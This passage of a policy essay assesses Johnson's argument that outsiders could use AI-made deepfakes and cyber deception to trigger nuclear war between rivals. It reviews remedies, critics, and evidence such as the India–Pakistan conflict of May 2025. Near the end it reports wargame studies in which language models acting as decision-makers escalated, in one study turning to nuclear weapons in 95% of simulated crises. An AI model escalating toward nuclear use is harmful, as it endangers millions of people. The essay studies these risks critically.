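The 2024 article contains a similar story set in 2030. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations add to the confusion, but Johnson does not say who is behind them. An American AI system recommends a show of force, and Washington sends a bomber over the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese system interprets American activity as a sign of a coming attack and advises a conventional first strike, which Chinese leaders authorise at 07:50. Five minutes later, 85 minutes after the collision, the American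 system recommends a limited nuclear response. Johnson notes that the war might not happen if human commanders gave themselves more time to think.

In the other Taiwan scenario, China invades the island. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs a naval base that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines, and Beijing thinks the Americans are trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. China attacks US forces in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons and, at the same time, detonates a nuclear device at high altitude off Hawaii as a warning.

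The rivals' own machines, military plans and fear of each other are enough to start either war without an outsider planning it. A government worried about these scenarios would need to restrain its own forces and test its own AI, which would help much more than catching a hidden instigator.

### What could stop the sequence?

Johnson groups his main remedies into safer weapons and stronger systems, better control procedures, and safeguards that limit the damage from mistakes. They would work at different points in the scenarios.

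Stronger cyber defences could stop the false-flag operation or keep the deepfake out of B's intelligence systems, but they would do nothing about false images of missile launchers on public websites. Johnson also points out that a ban on cyberattacks against NC3 would have little effect on non-state groups.

Independent verification would make leaders less likely to believe a deception. Johnson recommends independent sources for checking threats, better training, and exchanges of data between governments after an accident. Verification is probably the most direct remedy in the launcher and deepfake scenarios, because B acts on an unconfirmed claim. But it takes time, and B may distrust whatever C tells it.

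Safeguards such as stronger authentication codes protect against unauthorised launch orders, but they help less when a legitimate leader gives a proper order based on false information. Requiring a further check before launch would be more useful in that case.

Lower alert levels would give leaders time to make that check. Johnson suggests abandoning launch on warning and storing warheads separately from missiles. If these measures reduced the last number in the worked example from 0.01 to 0.001, the yearly risk would fall to 1 in 100,000, even if outsiders attempted just as many deceptions.

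Johnson notes that China and India have adopted policies of no first use. Such a policy would rule out a pre-emptive nuclear strike by B but not a conventional one, and C might not trust the promise in a crisis. Johnson doubts that states could verify such commitments but thinks a shared understanding is still worth pursuing.

He also proposes limits on AI in nuclear command systems and launch decisions. Governments have made some progress here. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed a broader political declaration on the responsible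 military use of AI. These commitments are useful, but the Biden-Xi agreement covers only two of the nuclear-armed states, and governments can change laws or ignore them.

Even if every nuclear-armed state kept such a promise, it would not prevent the wars in Johnson's four scenarios, which depend on deceiving people rather than on machines launching weapons by themselves. In the 2030 flash war, human leaders authorise the attacks, and investigators are reassured to find that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. A president with full control of the arsenal can still start a war after believing a false warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also raises the possibility of agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems. These would apply closer to where the deception happens, but they would help only if the people involved had enough time and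 independent information to recognise it.

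## How have other scholars responded, and what has later evidence shown?

Reviewers praised *AI and the Bomb*, but few seem to have examined its claim about catalytic nuclear war. The stronger challenges come from scholars who study related questions, such as whether cyberattacks lead to war. Events since 2021 show that fakes can reach leaders and sometimes fool them, but they provide much less evidence about whether a deceived leader would use nuclear weapons.

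### Reviews of the book

Douglas Shaw reviewed Johnson's book very favourably in the December 2023 issue of Arms Control Today (Arms Control Association, 2023), calling it the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years. Two months earlier, as a senior adviser to the president of NTI, Shaw had moderated the seminar at which Johnson presented the book. Such connections are common in a small field, but this one makes the review a poor guide to what sceptics thought.

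Shaw accepts the catalytic thesis and adds that few countries acquired nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so deterrence could work mostly between pairs of nuclear-armed countries, while AI might now give many more actors a way to interfere. He doesn't ask why anyone would want to start such a war, how they would stay hidden or why leaders would believe them. One of his examples counts against the thesis, because it involves a private outsider who seems to have acted out of fear of escalation. Elon Musk changed the operations of his satellite network Starlink, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat.

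Anna Nadibaidze reviewed Johnson's book for International Affairs in 2023, and M. E. Carranza reviewed it for Choice. The bookseller Schweitzer quotes one sentence from each review. Carranza calls the book excellent, and Nadibaidze recommends it to policymakers, especially in nuclear states. Neither sentence mentions catalytic war, and booksellers tend to choose the most favorable lines. Erica and Shawn Lonergan reviewed the book for Perspectives on Politics, which published their review online in May 2025.

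Shorter online reviews are also favourable. Modern Diplomacy called the book "extremely perceptive" in 2024. Stratheia's *Book Review* summarises the book's argument about nuclear risk as one about AI inside nuclear systems, a different danger from an outsider using AI to deceive a government.

### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

The Lonergans pose a more serious challenge in their own book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, where they argue that cyber operations between rival states seldom escalate. Such operations are usually secret, so the victim faces less pressure to respond. They also do limited harm, and much of their value lies in the intelligence they collect. Even a government that wants to escalate by hacking during a crisis will often fail, because a serious effect requires access, time and the right technical conditions, which rarely come together when the government needs them.

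This is a problem for Johnson's first scenario, in which a cyberattack convinces one state that its rival is about to strike. It may be a bigger problem for a non-state group, which would have to deceive two governments and be ready whenever a crisis began.

Johnson could reply that the Lonergans explain the behaviour of rivals who mostly want to avoid war. A third party that wants a war would choose whatever attack seemed most frightening, and would have no reason to keep it secret as long as the victim blamed the wrong state. His article on catalytic war came out before their book, so it doesn't include this reply. In it, he argued that AI would help outsiders mainly by distorting the information around a decision, which doesn't require access to NC3. That avoids part of the objection, but it doesn't explain why a state that suffered a cyberattack would expect a nuclear one.

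### Could AI help an outsider break in?

The Lonergans' point about time and technical conditions may weaken as AI improves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Johnson's book, warns that AI is a powerful tool for undermining cyber defences and that an adversary could use it to threaten command and control. It also acknowledges that AI could improve cybersecurity. The paper is about competition between states, so "adversary" probably means a rival rather than a third party.

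To fake an attack convincingly, an outsider who had broken into some computers would still have to make several independent sources show the same thing, which is much harder than breaking in.

### Is AI any good at command?

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen doubt that AI can do what military enthusiasts expect. They argue that machine learning is limited to induction, or generalising from many past cases. In their view, commanders need abduction, or finding the best explanation for a particular set of facts, because each war is different. They conclude that more data and computing power will not solve this problem.

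Their notes cite several of Johnson's works on AI and military decisions, but not his article on catalytic war. Still, a warning centre is a good example of the difficulty they describe, since it has no past nuclear missile attacks to generalise from.

If Hunter and Bowen are right, Johnson's argument may become stronger, because a machine that is bad at explaining unusual events would be easy to deceive, and dangerous if officers trusted it anyway. Johnson makes a similar point when he warns about automation bias. Hunter and Bowen's objection also does not apply to the outsider, who only needs AI to make a convincing fake.

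It matters more whether militaries will give AI this role. AI Frontiers reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions. This is some evidence against Johnson's suggestion that China might automate heavily, though secret projects would not appear in such a list. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better.

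### Could deception make war less likely?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, takes almost the opposite view of deception in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). Johnson and others worry that AI will find hidden missiles and submarines, but Geist argues that it can also help the side hiding its weapons, by improving decoys and other forms of deception. An attacker who cannot be sure of destroying the other side's weapons has good reason not to attack.

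Johnson could answer that the same tools would help a third party. Uncertainty restrains a leader who hopes to gain from an attack, but it may do little to restrain one who believes that missiles are already on their way. This too is a reply on Johnson's behalf, since the catalytic article predates Geist's book. The reply is incomplete because, as Schelling pointed out, leaders whose weapons can survive an attack can risk waiting. Geist's argument is therefore somewhat reassuring about countries whose forces can survive an attack, but much less so about others. Horowitz reached a similar conclusion about which states would adopt AI dangerously.

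RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, considers nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate as ways that AI might wipe out humanity. It concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible. This is compatible with Johnson's argument, since he does not claim that a catalytic war would kill everyone. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could kill many millions of people and still fall far short of extinction.

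### Later work, with and without a third party

Much of the recent work that supports Johnson's fears is about mistakes by the rivals themselves. Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) cites him often, but says its main subject is inadvertent escalation. She argues that Russia and the West understand deterrence differently, with Russia combining military and non-military pressure in both peacetime and war. AI systems that reflect these different assumptions could misread the other side even if they worked as intended.

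Zatsepina accepts that AI could in theory make deterrence more stable, but thinks this would require transparent algorithms, agreed rules and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. A third party could exploit the misunderstandings she describes, but these would be dangerous even if no third party were involved.

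In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information, speed up escalation and worsen human blind spots without anyone meaning harm. Biddle (2026) goes further in his headline, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. Such an incident would support the catalytic thesis only if an outsider had deliberately caused it, and neither his headline nor his summary mentions an outsider.

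Herbert Lin comes closer to Johnson's subject in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He expects more actors to be able to spread disinformation because language models take little expertise to use. His three hypothetical crises are one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one that begins with a NATO exercise in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The wider ability to deceive would increase the number of possible instigators of a catalytic war only if some of these actors want a war.

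*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) addresses one part of the third-party problem, attribution. Launch-detection satellites and forensic analysis of nuclear material have meant that nobody could expect to attack the United States with nuclear weapons and get away with it. The paper suggests that AI might change this, perhaps by spreading disinformation that hides the attacker's identity. This would weaken Iklé's old argument that fear of discovery restrains an instigator. But disinformation would not alter the physical evidence, so it would probably delay identification of the attacker rather than prevent it. A delay might still be enough for the instigator to succeed if leaders retaliated within hours.

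*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines whether smaller conflicts could draw in the great powers. It concludes that AI is "somewhat likely" to make this happen more often, through autonomous weapons in proxy wars, shorter decision times and disinformation that makes crises harder to calm. This differs slightly from catalytic war because the smaller parties need not intend to make the great powers fight each other.

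The paper leaves several counterarguments open. The most interesting one for Johnson's argument is that deniability may prevent escalation. Johnson assumes that a frightened government will blame its rival when it isn't sure who attacked. But that uncertainty also gives a government that doesn't want a war an excuse not to retaliate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the leaders already want to fight.

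### Fakes that reached leaders

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that if American sensors reported an attack, officials would try to confirm it with secret and public sources, which might include social media and foreign news. A deepfake could then look like independent confirmation of a false alarm and influence a nuclear decision. The deepfake and the alarm would have to coincide, either by chance or because somebody had arranged both.

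Dumbacher does not say who would make the fake, but her proposals would help regardless of who made it. She would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, label machine-generated intelligence, and perhaps require time to check the evidence before a president could act. She argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because it could still retaliate after an attack.

Her two real examples are less alarming, and neither led to a nuclear crisis. In 2022 a widely shared deepfake showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. A year later, another made people think that Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation.

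Other fakes have reached senior officials privately. Vandenbroeck's *AI Is Supercharging Disinformation Warfare* describes how, in June 2025, unknown people impersonated the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. Some messages included a convincing imitation of his voice. The recipients were not deceived for long enough to cause a diplomatic incident, but the case shows that an unidentified outsider can get a fake message to a foreign minister.

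AI Frontiers reports that deepfakes have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. This is good evidence for Johnson's claim that leaders can fall for fakes. It is weaker evidence that they would launch missiles because of one, since a launch could destroy their country, while sharing a false image carries little risk for them.

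States also use these methods in their own conflicts. In October 2022 Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine was preparing to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) cites the scholar Polina Sinovets, who argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) also mentions the dirty bomb claim. The episode is evidence that disinformation can raise nuclear tension, but the deceiver was one of the countries at war rather than a third party.

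*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes how people who expect deepfakes also reject genuine material. Growing suspicion of fakes could make a leader harder to provoke with a false video, but the leader might also dismiss real evidence that a rival's missiles had not moved. That would weaken one of the remedies for Johnson's scenarios.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

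The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the closest recent case to Johnson's scenario, because it involved two nuclear-armed states, a terrorist attack and a large amount of fabricated media. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. A militant group called the Resistance Front claimed responsibility, then withdrew the claim and said hackers had posted it. On 7 May, India launched missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May.

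Most of the well-known fakes appeared after the fighting began. One deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and Indian news outlets repeated it, according to the investigative group Bellingcat. Indian television channels also falsely reported an attack on the port of Karachi. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, cited a forged front page of a British newspaper in parliament to praise his country's air force.

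There is no public sign that a third party made these fakes to widen the war. The fakes made one side or the other look good, so partisans in both countries had an obvious motive to make and share them. Dar was either fooled or willing to seem so, but he used the forgery to boast about a conflict that was already over. There is no public evidence that either government ordered a strike because of fabricated media.

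The conflict between India and Pakistan supports the older and simpler part of Johnson's argument. Militants with guns can still provoke fighting between two nuclear-armed states, and leaders may retaliate while responsibility is in dispute. It is less clear that the attackers wanted a war between the two states, and if India was right about Pakistan's involvement, they were not really a third party. The fighting also stopped after four days. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and claimed credit for it, while India said that the two militaries had arranged it directly.

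### Would deceived leaders use nuclear weapons?

Johnson called for wargames because researchers cannot answer this question from history. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports one of the most relevant wargames, which involved 580 players. The researchers varied whether teams had a cyber weapon for use against their rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and whether their own NC3 was vulnerable to one.

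Players who feared for their own systems showed no immediate tendency to strike first with nuclear weapons, which counts against Johnson's suggestion that leaders who distrust their information may pre-empt. But vulnerability did encourage players to automate or delegate launch decisions, as he predicted. The greater danger came from teams that were overconfident about their cyber weapons and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. This danger arose between rivals, and the game did not include a third party trying to deceive them.

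A survey experiment also gives some reason to expect restraint. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack, even when they thought the two were similarly serious. But people answering a survey are not under the same pressure as a president.

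In newer wargames, AI models make the decisions. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025) describes how Schneider gave five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the role of strategic decision-makers, and they tended to escalate. According to AI Frontiers, a King's College London study found that language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These results are a good reason not to let such models make launch decisions, but they are poor evidence about how human leaders would react to a false report.

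The Irregular Warfare Center warns that planners may start to think of a pre-emptive strike as normal if an AI wargame repeatedly recommends one. A better test of Johnson's thesis would put experienced officials in the same crisis, give only some of them fake evidence planted by an outsider, let everyone check the evidence, and compare how many in each group chose to attack.
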